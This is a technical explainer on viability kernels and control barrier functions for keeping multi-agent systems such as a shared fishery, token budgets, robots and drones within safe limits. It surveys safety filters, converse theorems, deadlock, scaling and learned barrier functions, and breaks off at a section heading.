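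One example is a power network of 100 generating units, each of which must keep its voltage between 47.2 and 48.6 volts. At 47.2 volts, a unit's controller supplies enough current to raise the voltage even under the heaviest load. At 48.6 volts, it lowers the voltage even with no load. At either limit, neighbours within the same range can only push the unit's voltage back inside. Two checks per unit therefore certify the network, and adding a unit takes two more checks and leaves the existing certificates unchanged.

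The fishing agents share one stock, so adding an agent affects all the others. A sixth agent that also needs 4 units raises the smallest viable stock from 40 to 48 and lowers the equal quota at a stock of 60 from 8 units to 6. At a stock of 45, the operator would have to turn it away. The lake cannot support more than 12 such agents at any stock. If an agent leaves, the remaining quotas are still safe.

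Owners may also want to change quotas without a central planner. In Tan and colleagues' scheme, each subsystem works out how much outside influence it can withstand and how far it can limit its own influence on others, then negotiates contracts with its neighbours. At a stock of 60, for instance, one agent could have 12 units if the other four accepted 7 each. Tan and colleagues proved, under technical assumptions, that the negotiation ends and finds compatible contracts whenever they exist, provided that influence never runs in a loop or the subsystems are all alike. Agents that share a stock influence one another in both directions, so the result could apply to them only if they are alike.

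### Stale readings and simultaneous requests

A quota that depends on the stock is safe only if the agents have an accurate reading of the stock. At a full lake, each agent may take 16 units. If all five do, the stock falls to 40 and the quota to 4. Suppose one agent has not received the new reading and takes 16 again while the others take 4 each. Only 8 units remain, and they double to 16, which is too few for the next harvest.

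If a reading can overstate the stock by at most e units, the agents can subtract e before they calculate their quotas, though each may still take 4 units. With a reading of 60 and a possible error of 5, the quota falls from 8 units to 7. Old readings can require a much larger margin, because the stock in the example fell by 60 units in one round. The operator could instead set a fixed cap, which requires no readings once the starting stock is known to be safe. A cap of 6 units per agent is safe from any stock of 60 or more.

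The operator could permit every safe allocation by replacing quotas with software that approves requests one at a time and holds back 4 units for each agent that has not yet asked. At a stock of 60, the first agent could receive up to 24 units, and the others could still meet their needs. As with the token budgets, simultaneous requests are a risk. If the software checked two requests before recording either, it could approve 24 units for each, which would empty the lake once the other three agents received their 4 units each. The software must therefore check each request and reserve the units in a single step that no other request can interrupt.

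Contracts must also reflect this timing. Tan and colleagues assume that each subsystem learns its neighbours' current influence through communication before it chooses an action. Agents that act simultaneously cannot do this, so they need contracts based on the stricter order of moves in the leadership kernel.

### What supports the guarantee

The owner of a language-model agent might base a guarantee on tests, but the results may not hold in a different group of agents. *Emergence World* (2026), which presents a platform for long-running multi-agent simulations, warns that a model certified in isolation may behave unsafely among models from other vendors. It recommends testing models in representative mixtures. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) examines rules that determine which agents bear the consequences when a group gets into trouble, and finds that a rule's safety depends on the population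 of agents. Its certification procedure calls for a new certificate after any change to the model, the prompt, the rule or the software that coordinates the agents.

A quota that outside software enforces does not depend on such tests. The owner could replace the model without renewing the certificate for the stock, as long as the agent had no other way to reach the fish.

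## How do control barrier functions relate to viability kernels?

Software that enforces limits on agents needs a test for each action they propose. The regulation map is such a test, but it requires the viability kernel, which is often too hard to compute. Engineers who work on robots and cars often use a *control barrier function* instead. This is a function h of the state, together with an inequality that the agents' actions must satisfy at each moment. As long as the actions satisfy it, the system stays in the region where h is zero or more.

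### The barrier inequality

Let C be the set of states where h(x) ≥ 0. In continuous time, h is a control barrier function if, for every state x in C, some available action u satisfies

∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The left side is the rate at which h changes under the action u. On the right side, α is a continuous, increasing function with α(0) = 0. Most designers choose α(h) = γh, where γ is a positive constant. The inequality lets h fall quickly while the system is far from the edge of C, more slowly as it gets closer, and not at all on the edge. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023) compare this effect to braking in *A Forward Reachability Perspective on Control Barrier Functions and Discount Factors*.

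With α(h) = γh, the proof that C is invariant takes four steps:

1. A policy that always satisfies the inequality gives h′ ≥ −γh along the system's path.
2. The product e^(γt)h changes at the rate e^(γt)(h′ + γh), which is never negative.
3. The product therefore never falls below its starting value, so h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−γt)h(x(0)).
4. If the path starts in C, then h(x(0)) is zero or more, and so is every later value of h.

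Strictly, this argument also needs the inequality to hold slightly beyond the edge of C. *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability* (Mestres and Cortés, 2024) states that the inequality needs to hold only in C if the gradient of h is nonzero everywhere on the edge and the policy does not change too abruptly from one state to the next. On the edge, the inequality is then Nagumo's condition.

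If C also lies inside the constraint set, every state in C has a path that stays in the constraint set forever, so C is part of the viability kernel. A valid barrier function therefore certifies an inner approximation of the kernel.

Nagumo's condition alone is enough to show that a set is viable. Hirsch, Fernández Fisac and Herbert (2025), in *Viscosity CBFs*, argue that the real advantage of barrier functions is that they limit how fast the system can approach the edge of the set. The software can enforce this limit before the system reaches the edge.

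For systems that run in rounds, the corresponding inequality is

h(f(x, u)) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x), with 0 < γ ≤ 1

After t rounds, h is at least (1 − γ)^t times its starting value, so again it cannot become negative. If γ = 1, the inequality only requires the next state to be in C.

### Good and bad barrier functions for the lake

For the five-agent lake, h(x) = x − 40 is a barrier function, because a harvest of 20 never reduces a stock of 40 or more. The inequality limits the total harvest to

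H ≤ x − 20 − (1 − γ)(x − 40)/2

At a stock of 60, the limit is 40 units if γ = 1 and 35 if γ = 0.5. The first figure is the upper end of the regulation map, so with γ = 1 the barrier function forbids no safe harvest. Smaller values of γ forbid some safe harvests but slow the decline. If the agents start with a full lake and always take as much as the inequality allows, they get:

| γ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Stock afterwards |
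|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 65 | 42.5 | 31.3 | 25.6 | 43.8 |
| 0.1 | 53 | 49.7 | 46.7 | 44.1 | 79.4 |

Greedy agents end up with more fish under the stricter rule, both in their nets and in the lake.

An operator who knew only the collapse level might choose h(x) = x − 5 instead. With γ = 1, the inequality then allows any harvest up to x − 2.5. At a stock of 30, the software accepts a harvest of 20, which leaves a stock of 20 at the next step. The inequality then allows a harvest of at most 17.5, but the agents need 20, so no harvest satisfies both requirements. A smaller γ would reveal this conflict earlier, but from a stock of 30, collapse is already unavoidable if the agents harvest what they need.

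The function x − 5 therefore isn't a barrier function for agents that must eat, although it would be one if they could stop fishing. Whether a function is a barrier function depends on which actions are available, so a designer who ignores the agents' minimum needs will get a certificate that doesn't guarantee safety.

In some systems, the action does not directly affect the rate of change of the obvious choice of h. In the fishery of Béné and colleagues, managers control only the rate at which fishing effort changes. If h is the fish stock minus its minimum, its rate of change depends only on the stock and the present effort, so the inequality gives the same result whether managers are reducing effort or increasing it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) points to *high-order* barrier functions, which also constrain later derivatives. Alternatively, the designer can make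 h depend on effort as well as stock, as the curved edge of that fishery's kernel does.

### Safety filters

A *safety filter* changes a proposed action as little as possible so that the system stays in a safe set. If the agents propose the action û, the standard filter, as set out in *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026), chooses the available action u that minimises

‖u − û‖² subject to ∇h(x) · f(x, u) ≥ −γh(x)

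In many systems, the velocity depends linearly on the action, so the inequality does too. If the bounds on the action are also linear, the filter solves a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints, which computers can solve fast enough for real-time use. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) developed this approach for use in cars. It combines the barrier inequality with another inequality that steers the system towards a goal.

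Suppose the lake holds 60 units, γ is 0.5, and the five agents propose to take 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 units. Their total of 40 exceeds the limit of 35. The filter cannot reduce the first agent's catch below its need of 4, so it takes 1.25 units from each of the others, leaving catches of 4, 4.75, 6.75, 8.75 and 10.75.

The smallest change is not necessarily fair. If the last agent had asked for 20 units instead of 12, the filter would have given it about 16.3 and cut the second agent to 4. Agents that learn how the filter works can gain by exaggerating their requests. The stock remains safe either way, but an operator who cares how the units are divided needs quotas or a different objective.

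The filter also fails if no available action satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to find regions where some available action always satisfies it, for linear systems with limited actions. The paper's tests also identify conflicts that cannot be removed by changing the final constant in the barrier inequalities.

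Conflicts are especially likely when an operator uses several barrier functions at once. Hirsch and colleagues proved, for a generalised kind of barrier function, that the larger of two barrier functions with the same α is also a barrier function, so the union of the two certified sets is safe. Their intersection may not be safe, because the action that keeps the system in one set may take it out of the other.

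### When does a safe set have a barrier function?

If a search for a barrier function fails, the set may be unsafe, or it may be safe but have no barrier function of the kind the designer was looking for. *Converse theorems* give conditions under which every safe set has a barrier function of that kind.

The simplest case is a closed and bounded set with a differentiable function h that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside, and whose gradient is not zero on the edge. If some sufficiently smooth policy keeps the system in the set, then h is a barrier function. The proof uses the lowest rate of change of h that the safe policy produces among the states where h is between 0 and r. This rate is finite because the set is bounded, and it cannot be negative on the edge, by Nagumo's condition. One can therefore choose an α that rises steeply enough to satisfy the inequality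 everywhere.

In an unbounded set, the choice of h matters. Mestres and Cortés give the example

x′ = xy + 1, y′ = −y + u

with the limit x ≥ 0. The limit is safe, because x always rises when it reaches zero. But h = x is not a barrier function. At any fixed positive x, a sufficiently negative y makes x fall as fast as one likes, and no α that depends only on x can allow for that. The function e^y·x describes the same set and does work. With u = 0, it changes at the rate e^y, which is always positive.

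They proved that a safe set described by a differentiable function h has a barrier function if any of several conditions holds. One is that a safe policy keeps every path that starts inside the set away from the edge, so h stays above a positive level that may depend on the starting point. Another is that the dynamics, the safe policy and h are all polynomials. They also proved that, even without such conditions, every safe set has an *extended* barrier function, which allows a more general α.

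#### What can go wrong at the edge

*Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions* (Liu, 2020) notes that an early version of the theory required only that h not fall on the edge of the set, and that this condition is unsound. For example, take the continuous-time lake, where x′ = x/2 − H and H is at least 20, and let h(x) = (x − 20)³. The gradient of h is zero at a stock of 20, so h does not fall there at any harvest rate. This h also satisfies the full barrier inequality with α(h) = 30h^(2/3). Yet any stock between 20 and 40 will eventually drop below 20, whatever the allowed harvest rate. The usual choice, α(h) = γh, rules out this h because, for every γ, the inequality fails at stocks just above 20.

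If the gradient is not zero on the edge, the edge must be smooth. Many kernels have corners, including the one that Chapel and Deffuant calculated for a growing population. An ordinary barrier function with a nonzero gradient on the edge cannot describe such a kernel exactly and must leave out some viable states.

A barrier function may also exist when no continuous policy can use it. Hirsch and colleagues consider a point that moves left or right at a speed of exactly 1 and must stay between −1 and 1. The function 1 − x² is a barrier function, since the point can always turn back towards the middle. But the only continuous policies are to go left forever or to go right forever, and both take the point out of the interval, so a safe policy has to switch direction. An agent that can only run a job at full speed or not at all has a similar problem.

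A system with smooth dynamics can be safe without having a barrier function that depends on the state alone. In *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential Inclusions*, Maghenem and Sanfelice (2022) constructed a safe system with smooth dynamics for which no continuous function of the state meets any of the standard barrier conditions. They then proved that, under mild conditions, a system is safe exactly when it has a barrier function that may also vary with time. They build this function from the set of states the system can reach, which is often hard to compute.

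#### Robustness

Liu used a different approach, for systems whose policy is already fixed. Suppose such a system avoids an unsafe region even if a disturbance changes its velocity by up to δ at every moment. Under mild technical conditions, the system then has a barrier function that remains valid under any smaller disturbance. Liu builds this barrier function from a *Lyapunov function*, a standard tool for proving that a system returns to a set after being pushed away.

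In the continuous-time lake, x − 40 is a barrier function but not a robust one. At a stock of 40, a harvest rate of 20 balances growth, so even the smallest unexpected loss of fish dooms the stock. The function x − 45 is robust because the fish increase by 2.5 units per unit of time at a stock of 45. The agents can therefore withstand any smaller rate of loss. Robustness is sufficient but not necessary for a barrier function, and an operator who wants it has to exclude the edge of the kernel from the safe region.

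### Barrier functions from value functions

None of these theorems gives a practical way to construct h. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) notes that finding a valid barrier function for a general nonlinear system can be difficult. The Hamilton–Jacobi method instead calculates its value function, the best achievable worst margin, directly from the dynamics and the limits.

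*Robust Control Barrier-Value Functions for Safety-Critical Control* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2021) showed how control barrier functions relate to viability kernels. Wherever the infinite-horizon value function is differentiable, some action keeps its value from falling, so the function satisfies the barrier inequality for any α. If it is differentiable throughout the kernel, it is a barrier function for the whole kernel.

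The lake example shows why differentiability matters. Its value function is x − 20 inside the kernel but drops abruptly from 20 to below zero at the kernel's edge. A filter using x − 20 with γ = 0.5 would allow a harvest rate of 30 at a stock of 40, and the stock would leave the kernel immediately.

One could instead use only actions that never reduce the value. This is safe but very restrictive, because the system can never move closer to its limits. Engineers often apply the safe action only when the value is close to zero, which can make the system jerk back and forth.

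Choi and colleagues' solution is the *control barrier-value function*. Without disturbances, it is

B(x, τ) = max over policies of [ min over 0 ≤ s ≤ τ of e^(γs) l(x(s)) ]

where l is the margin to the limits and τ is the time remaining. The only change from the ordinary value function is the factor e^(γs), which gives later margins more weight. Since this factor is always positive, it cannot change the sign of a margin. B is therefore non-negative in exactly the same states as the ordinary value function, and those states form the finite-horizon kernel. But the equation for B now contains the term γB, so some available action always satisfies

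−∂B/∂τ + ∇B · f(x, u) + γB ≥ 0

wherever B has a gradient. This is a barrier inequality with an extra term for the passing of time. A filter that uses it has a solution at all such points, because the calculation of B already took the limits on the agents' actions into account.

In one test, a simulated vehicle moved at a fixed speed and could only steer. With the finite-horizon barrier-value function, it avoided the obstacles and reached its goal within the time allowed. With an infinite-horizon barrier function, it also stayed safe but never reached the goal, because it had to remain able to avoid the obstacles forever. A finite horizon is better suited to a vehicle that will stop at its goal than to a fishery that must last.

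The method can fail when the horizon is extended indefinitely. For a lake with 39 units, the barrier-value function falls without limit as τ grows, while at 40 units it stays at 20. Choi and colleagues (2023) warn that the infinite-horizon version of the function may be unbounded and discontinuous, and that its equation may have several solutions.

One proposed method looks at paths that lead into a state instead of paths that lead out of it. It starts with a set that the operator wants to include, and finds all the states that the system can reach only by passing through that set. If these states form a region with a smooth boundary, that region is the smallest invariant set that contains the starting set.

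In the continuous-time lake, suppose the operator starts with stocks between 60 and 80. The stock can grow from 45 to 50, or shrink from 95 to 90, without passing through this range. The method therefore adds nothing, and the agents can hold the stock between 60 and 80. If the operator instead starts with stocks between 30 and 50, the method adds every smaller stock, because stocks below 40 can only shrink. The resulting set extends to an empty lake, so it is no use as a certificate.

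The function that describes these sets is bounded, uniquely solves its equation, and is continuous if γ is large enough. If it is also continuously differentiable inside the set, it is a barrier function. Conversely, every barrier function with α(h) = γh is a function of this kind for its own set. The method can therefore sometimes turn a kernel with a smooth boundary into a barrier function, but the operator has to know the kernel first.

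Hirsch and colleagues removed the need for a gradient by defining the barrier inequality in the weaker sense that mathematicians use for the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They proved that a function satisfies this inequality exactly when it is a barrier-value function that does not change with the horizon. They expect, but have not yet proved, that if the calculation converges as the horizon grows, it will produce such a function for the whole kernel. *Refining Control Barrier Functions through Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2022) notes that the calculation becomes much harder as the number of state variables grows.

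### Splitting one inequality among several agents

A barrier inequality for a shared system usually involves every agent's action, so a single filter would need information about all of those actions and control over them. Robotics researchers have developed ways for each robot to run its own filter instead.

Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2016), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems*, consider robots that must keep a distance D from one another. Suppose two robots are a distance d apart and are approaching each other at a combined speed v. If their greatest decelerations are a₁ and a₂, they need a distance of v²/(2(a₁ + a₂)) to stop approaching. They are therefore safe if

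h = √(2(a₁ + a₂)(d − D)) − v ≥ 0

This function allows for braking, so it excludes doomed states in which the robots are still far enough apart but moving too fast to avoid a breach. The barrier inequality for h then takes the form

c₁ · u₁ + c₂ · u₂ ≤ b

where u₁ and u₂ are the robots' accelerations, and c₁, c₂ and b depend on their present positions and velocities. The robots can divide the right-hand side in proportion to their braking ability:

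c₁ · u₁ ≤ b·a₁/(a₁ + a₂)

c₂ · u₂ ≤ b·a₂/(a₁ + a₂)

Adding these two inequalities gives the original one, so the pair is safe if each robot satisfies its own. The more agile robot gets the larger share. If the robots do not know one another's limits, they can estimate them from local measurements.

This certificate depends on the robots cooperating. If two robots approach each other at a closing speed of 3 metres per second and can brake at 1 and 2 metres per second squared, they need 1.5 metres beyond the safety distance to stop closing. If the more agile robot maintains its speed, the other needs 4.5 metres. The first figure applies to a cooperative kernel, while the second allows for one kind of uncooperative behaviour.

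The lake's inequality can be split in the same way, with the shares as quotas. But a split can make an inequality impossible to satisfy even when the joint version has a solution. Suppose one agent gets 40 per cent of the permitted harvest and the other four get 15 per cent each. At a stock of 40, the group may take 20 units, so each of the four gets only 3, less than the 4 it needs. The operator can avoid this by reserving 4 units for every agent before dividing the rest.

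Crowding causes a similar problem for robots. Each neighbour adds an inequality, and a robot in a large group may have no acceleration that satisfies all of them. Wang, Ames and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safety Barrier Certificates for Collisions-Free Multirobot Systems*, add an emergency braking manoeuvre that always avoids a collision. They tested their method on wheeled robots whose original controllers were designed to make them collide. With the filters, all the robots avoided collisions and reached their goals.

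### Safe but deadlocked

A team of robots can satisfy every barrier inequality and still make no progress toward its goals. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) defines a robot as in *deadlock* when its filter keeps it stationary although it has not reached its goal.

The simplest case involves two robots that face each other, with each robot's goal behind the other robot on the same straight line. Their filters use h = d² − D², and each takes half of the inequality, which limits its speed towards the other to

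γ(d² − D²)/(4d)

If D is 1 metre and γ is 1, each robot may approach at 0.375 metres per second when they are 2 metres apart, but at only about 0.05 when they are 1.1 metres apart. They gradually come to a halt 1 metre apart.

The two robots deadlock even though either could step aside. Each robot's controller proposes to go straight ahead. At the safety distance, the filter rules out any movement towards the other robot and selects the remaining velocity closest to the proposal, which is zero rather than a sideways movement. The robots therefore stop on the edge of the safe set, where any progress towards their goals would break the limit. Grover and colleagues proved that this deadlock occurs however strongly each robot's controller pulls it towards its goal.

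A small random push can free the robots, but they may get stuck again. Wang and colleagues detect deadlocks and push the robots in a consistent direction, much as traffic rules tell drivers which side to pass on. Grover and colleagues designed controllers that provably resolve deadlocks, and demonstrated them with two and three robots. *Adaptive Deadlock Avoidance for Decentralized Multi-agent Systems via CBF-inspired Risk Measurement* (2025) lets each robot switch on deadlock avoidance only when an indicator shows it is needed. Filters can also trap a single system. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies unwanted rest points, endless cycles and paths that run off to infinity.

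Software agents can deadlock too. Suppose two agents share ten processors, and each needs eight at once to finish its job. Each collects processors one at a time and keeps them until it finishes. If each holds five, neither can continue. A filter that only prevents the agents from using more than ten processors allows this deadlock, because they never exceed that limit.

Adding a deadline for each job to the limits makes this state doomed, along with some earlier ones. Once each agent holds three processors, for example, only four are free and each agent needs five more. A filter based on the new kernel would let one agent collect all eight processors it needs, but only while the other held no more than two.

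## What happens as the number of states and agents grows?

The grid algorithm has to check every combination of values of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, a system with three variables has a million cells, which a laptop can handle. The token budget with deadlines has one variable for the shared budget and one for the work each agent has left, so with ten agents it has eleven variables and 10²² cells. Storing one bit per cell would take more than a billion terabytes, and a computer that checked a billion cells a second would need about 300,000 years for a single pass.

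Control theorists call this the *curse of dimensionality*. *A Modified Riccati Transformation for Decentralized Computation of the Viability Kernel* (Kaynama and Oishi, 2013) puts the practical limit for grid methods at three or four state variables. The number of joint actions also multiplies with each added agent, so ten agents with ten possible actions each have 10¹⁰ joint actions to try in each cell.

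A system with many variables can still have a simple viability kernel. For this token budget, we only need to check that each agent has time to finish its work and that the budget covers all the agents' work. With ten agents, that means checking eleven inequalities instead of 10²² grid cells. Most methods for avoiding the curse of dimensionality depend on finding similar structure, and the others usually can't guarantee safety.

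### When only the total matters

The lake model needs only one state variable however many agents fish, because only their total catch affects the stock. If five agents each take between 4 and 10 whole units, there are 16,807 possible combinations of catches but only 31 totals. A thousand agents that each need 0.02 units have the same kernel as the original five, [40, 100].

The agents can differ. To find the guaranteed viability kernel, the operator adds the needs of the controlled agents to the caps of the others and doubles the sum. The result is exactly the smallest safe stock, as long as it does not exceed 100.

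The shortcut fails once agents keep something of their own between rounds, such as a private store of fish, because the total catch then no longer determines what happens to each agent.

### Counting identical agents

Suppose ten agents each have a private store with ten possible levels. Tracking the agents separately gives 10¹⁰ combinations. If the agents are identical, the program only has to track how many are at each level, which leaves 92,378 combinations. With 100 levels for the shared stock, this reduces the grid from a trillion cells to about 9 million.

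If agents have the same dynamics, needs and limits, we can count how many are in each condition, rather than track each agent separately, without losing any information about viability. This works because if we swap two of these agents in a viable state, along with the actions that the safe policy gives them, the new path is just as safe.

Counting how many agents are at each level works best when there are many agents and few levels. With ten levels, the number of states grows roughly as the ninth power of the number of agents, so a hundred agents have about 4.3 trillion states instead of 10¹⁰⁰. If each agent has 100 levels instead, even ten agents have about 43 trillion states, because counting can never reduce the number for ten agents by more than a factor of 10!, or about 3.6 million.

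### When one action is always best

In the lake, taking more than 20 units never helps the stock, so one can test any stock by following the single policy H = 20. De Lara, Gajardo and Vicencio (2020), in *Comparison Theorem for Viability Kernels via Conic Preorders*, extend this shortcut to continuous-time systems with many variables. They need an order on the states, such as "at least as many fish of every age", and three conditions:

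1. If two copies of the system receive the same actions, the copy that starts higher in the order stays at least as high.
2. Every action has a replacement that pushes the state at least as far up the order.
3. If a state and an action satisfy the limits, then any higher state satisfies them with the replacement action.

Under these conditions, the replacement actions alone give the full kernel. Switching any safe path to the replacement actions produces a new path that stays at least as high as the old one, so by the third condition it also satisfies the limits. Without the third condition, the theorem gives only an outer approximation.

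If the same replacement works for every action, simulating a single path is enough to test whether a state is viable, regardless of the number of variables. Covering all future time also requires showing where the path settles. This test could help with fish models that track each age group separately, which often have more than ten variables.

The paper's example has four state variables: the numbers of infected larvae, infected adults, uninfected larvae and uninfected adults in a mosquito population. Infected mosquitoes carry *Wolbachia*, a bacterium that makes them less able to transmit dengue. A state counts as higher if it has more infected and fewer uninfected mosquitoes. Under this ordering, the single best action is to release infected larvae at the maximum possible rate.

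The shortcut for the lake would no longer work if agents also had private stores with their own minimum levels. A larger harvest would fill the stores but drain the lake, so no single harvest level would be best for both.

### Splitting a system into parts

If a system consists of loosely linked parts, a program can compute a small kernel for each part and then combine them. Kaynama and Oishi worked out when this is valid for linear systems. One of their examples shows how it can go wrong:

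x₁′ = x₁ + u

x₂′ = x₂ − u

Here x₁, x₂ and u must all stay between −1 and 1. Taken alone, each part is viable everywhere within its limits, because some u can always hold it still. But the parts share u, and at x₁ = x₂ = 1 the first needs u = −1 while the second needs u = 1.

The sum x₁ + x₂ grows at a rate equal to itself, whatever u is, so the system eventually breaks a limit unless the sum starts at exactly zero. Over an infinite horizon, the true kernel is therefore a single line across the square, but combining the two separate kernels gives the whole square. The same mistake can occur when agents share a token budget and each agent's certificate assumes that the same tokens are available.

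If each part has its own action and its own limits, and neither part affects the other, combining their kernels gives the exact kernel for the whole system. If the first part affects the second but not the reverse, the program can treat the first part's state as an opponent of the second. Kaynama and Oishi proved that this gives an inner approximation of the kernel over a finite horizon. The guarantee holds only if the opponent can take every value from which the first part can stay within its limits for the remaining time.

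Few systems have this one-way form as written, so Kaynama and Oishi change the coordinates to produce it. A suitable change does not always exist, but it is more likely to when some variables move much faster than others. For a cart carrying two inverted pendulums, with four state variables, the split calculation took 4.27 seconds instead of 1,098 and found 74 per cent of the kernel. For a made-up system with six variables, it took an hour and its grids needed 110 megabytes of storage, while a single grid for the whole system would have needed about 380 terabytes. The proof covers the split but not the numerical errors of the grid solver used on each part.

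An operator can create this kind of structure by dividing the shared budget in advance. Each of the ten agents then has a problem with two variables, its own tokens and remaining work. Ten grids of 10,000 cells each replace a single grid of 10²² cells. As with the separate ponds, this division excludes some viable states.

For linear systems with convex limits, the sampling method of Kaynama and colleagues tests one state at a time, so it avoids both grids and splitting. However, as the number of variables grows, a polytope with a fixed number of corners generally covers a smaller share of a rounded kernel.

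The method also allows for controllers that measure the state only at intervals. If the state has a speed of at most M and the controller reads it every δ units of time, the program requires each reading to be at least Mδ inside the limits. For example, if a stock changes by at most 40 units per unit of time and the operator checks it every 0.05 units of time, the margin is 2 units.

### Learning the boundary

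A neural network can store the shape of a kernel in far less memory than a grid, but it needs examples to learn from. *VBOC* (La Rocca, Saveriano and Del Prete, 2023) generates these examples directly on the kernel's boundary for robot arms, whose state consists of the angle and speed of each joint. A state is outside the kernel if the arm is moving too fast to stop before it exceeds a limit.

Their program picks the joint angles and a direction of motion at random, then searches for the greatest speed in that direction from which the arm can still stop without exceeding its limits. That speed lies on the boundary of the safe region. After many such searches, the program trains a network to predict the greatest safe speed for any angles and direction.

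This description works because any lower speed in the same direction is also safe if the motors are strong enough to hold the arm still in any position. The method also assumes that every viable state can reach a rest point.

La Rocca and colleagues compared this method with two others on simulated pendulums with one, two and three links. One uses active learning, which trains a classifier on the most informative states, as Chapel and Deffuant did with points near the boundary. The other uses a neural network to solve the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted speed, in radians per second. The joints could move at up to 10 radians per second.

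| State variables | VBOC | Active learning | Hamilton–Jacobi |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 4.0 |

With six variables, VBOC took less than 30 minutes to become as accurate as active learning was after six hours. But its error on new states was about twice its error on the training data, and La Rocca and colleagues note that the computation required still grows exponentially. For agents with private stores, the same idea would mean training a network to predict the smallest safe shared stock, but this would remove only one of the eleven variables.

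The learned kernel also no longer guarantees safety. Where the network overestimates the maximum safe speed, an arm moving within the predicted limit can be unable to avoid violating its constraints, even if the network's average error is low.

An operator can measure how often a learned kernel fails by simulating paths from random states inside it. If 3,000 independent trials all stay within the limits, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that at most about 0.1 per cent of such states fail over the length of the simulation. But this figure applies only to states drawn the same way as the test states. If agents spend most of their time near the boundary, where the network's errors matter most, they may fail far more often. By contrast, the bounds that Tabbara and colleagues compute hold for every state in a certified cell.

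### Barrier functions for large teams

Robots that need to avoid collisions can mostly ignore distant members of the team. A *graph barrier function* therefore takes only a robot's neighbourhood as input, meaning its own state and those of the robots within sensing range. Every robot applies the same function, and the team is safe if the barrier inequality holds in every neighbourhood. Because the function accepts any number of neighbours, designers can train it on a small team and then use it on a large one.

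The GCBF+ method learns such a function together with a policy. During training, the program simulates the team and labels a neighbourhood unsafe if it contains a collision, and safe if the current policy then avoids collisions for a fixed time. If a collision comes later in the simulation, the earlier state gets no label, because the collision may have been unavoidable from there or a better policy might have prevented it. The program then adjusts the network so that the function is positive on safe examples, negative on unsafe ones, and satisfies the barrier inequality on the sampled states.

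Bousias, Lindemann and Pappas (2025), in *Deep Equivariant Multi-Agent Control Barrier Functions*, trained GCBF+ on eight simulated drones and tested it on up to 512. They also built a version whose network treats scenes as the same if they differ only by a shift or a rotation about a vertical axis, since neither changes whether the drones are safe. The table shows the percentage of drones that avoided every collision in tests without obstacles.

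| Drones | GCBF+ | With symmetry |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 100 |
| 16 | 100 | 100 |
| 64 | 96.5 | 98.8 |
| 512 | 77.8 | About 90 |

All the teams flew in the same volume of space, so the larger teams were also more crowded, and the test cannot separate the effect of team size from that of crowding. Bousias and colleagues also tried filters that solve the barrier inequalities exactly. These kept every drone safe in teams of 8 and 16, but for larger teams the computation exceeded the available time and memory.

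The percentages are shares of drones, not of whole runs. If each of 64 drones had an independent 98.8 per cent chance of avoiding collisions, all 64 would avoid them in only 46 per cent of runs. This difference matters for shared resources, because every agent fails at once if the stock collapses.

GCBF+ requires a model of how the robots move. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, remove this requirement with a method called DGPPO. For any fixed policy, let V(x) be the lowest margin to the limits along the path that the policy produces from state x. One round later, the remaining path no longer includes x, so its lowest margin is the same or higher. V therefore never falls along the path, and it satisfies the barrier inequality wherever it is non-negative. DGPPO can learn V from simulated runs without the equations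 of motion.

V certifies only the states from which that policy is safe. In the lake, if each agent always takes 8 units, V is non-negative only for stocks of 80 and above. If each takes 4, V is non-negative on the whole kernel. DGPPO therefore keeps improving the policy and relearning V. Each update makes the policy better at its task where it satisfies the inequality, and reduces the violation where it doesn't.

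Zhang and colleagues simulated teams of three agents on seven tasks, using the same settings throughout, and the safety rates were close to 100 per cent. On one task, they also tried teams of five and seven and got similar results. On another, replacing the learned function with the plain margin to the limits lowered the safety rate by about 15 per cent.

Neither method proves that a trained team is safe, so the safety rates are only measurements. *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (Eappen, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) states the theorem behind GCBF+, which requires the barrier inequality to hold for every agent at every safe state. Training checks only a sample of states, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their own version of the condition is hard to satisfy everywhere through learning.

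Eappen and colleagues use GCBF+ beneath a planner that gives each robot a sequence of places to visit. An older approach plans all the paths together and adds constraints for every pair of robots. The number of pairs rises from 10 for five robots to 496 for 32, and earlier tests of that approach timed out even on simple tasks with five robots. Eappen and colleagues' planner takes about a second and can handle at least 32 robots. Eappen and colleagues left obstacles out of their scaling tests because GCBF+ is known to deadlock around them.

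Other recent systems do have a firm guarantee, but only for a very short time. *Graph-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Time-Varying Topology* (Xiao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes wheeled robots that scan the half-circle in front of them with lasers. Before each move, software predicts where the robot will be at the next step and checks that a safety disc around that position fits within the space the lasers show to be clear. If the disc does not fit, the software looks for the closest safe alternative at the proposed speed or 80 per cent of it.

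This check covers only the next step. In the lake example, the same kind of check would test only whether the next stock is at least 20, so it would allow a harvest of 20 from the doomed stock of 39.

Graph barrier functions are also poorly suited to a single shared stock. They rely on distant robots not affecting one another. Every agent that draws on a shared stock affects all the others, so each agent's neighbourhood would be the whole group. Graph barrier functions are better suited to resources that have a location, such as road space or local wireless capacity, than to a common token budget.

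### Infinitely many agents

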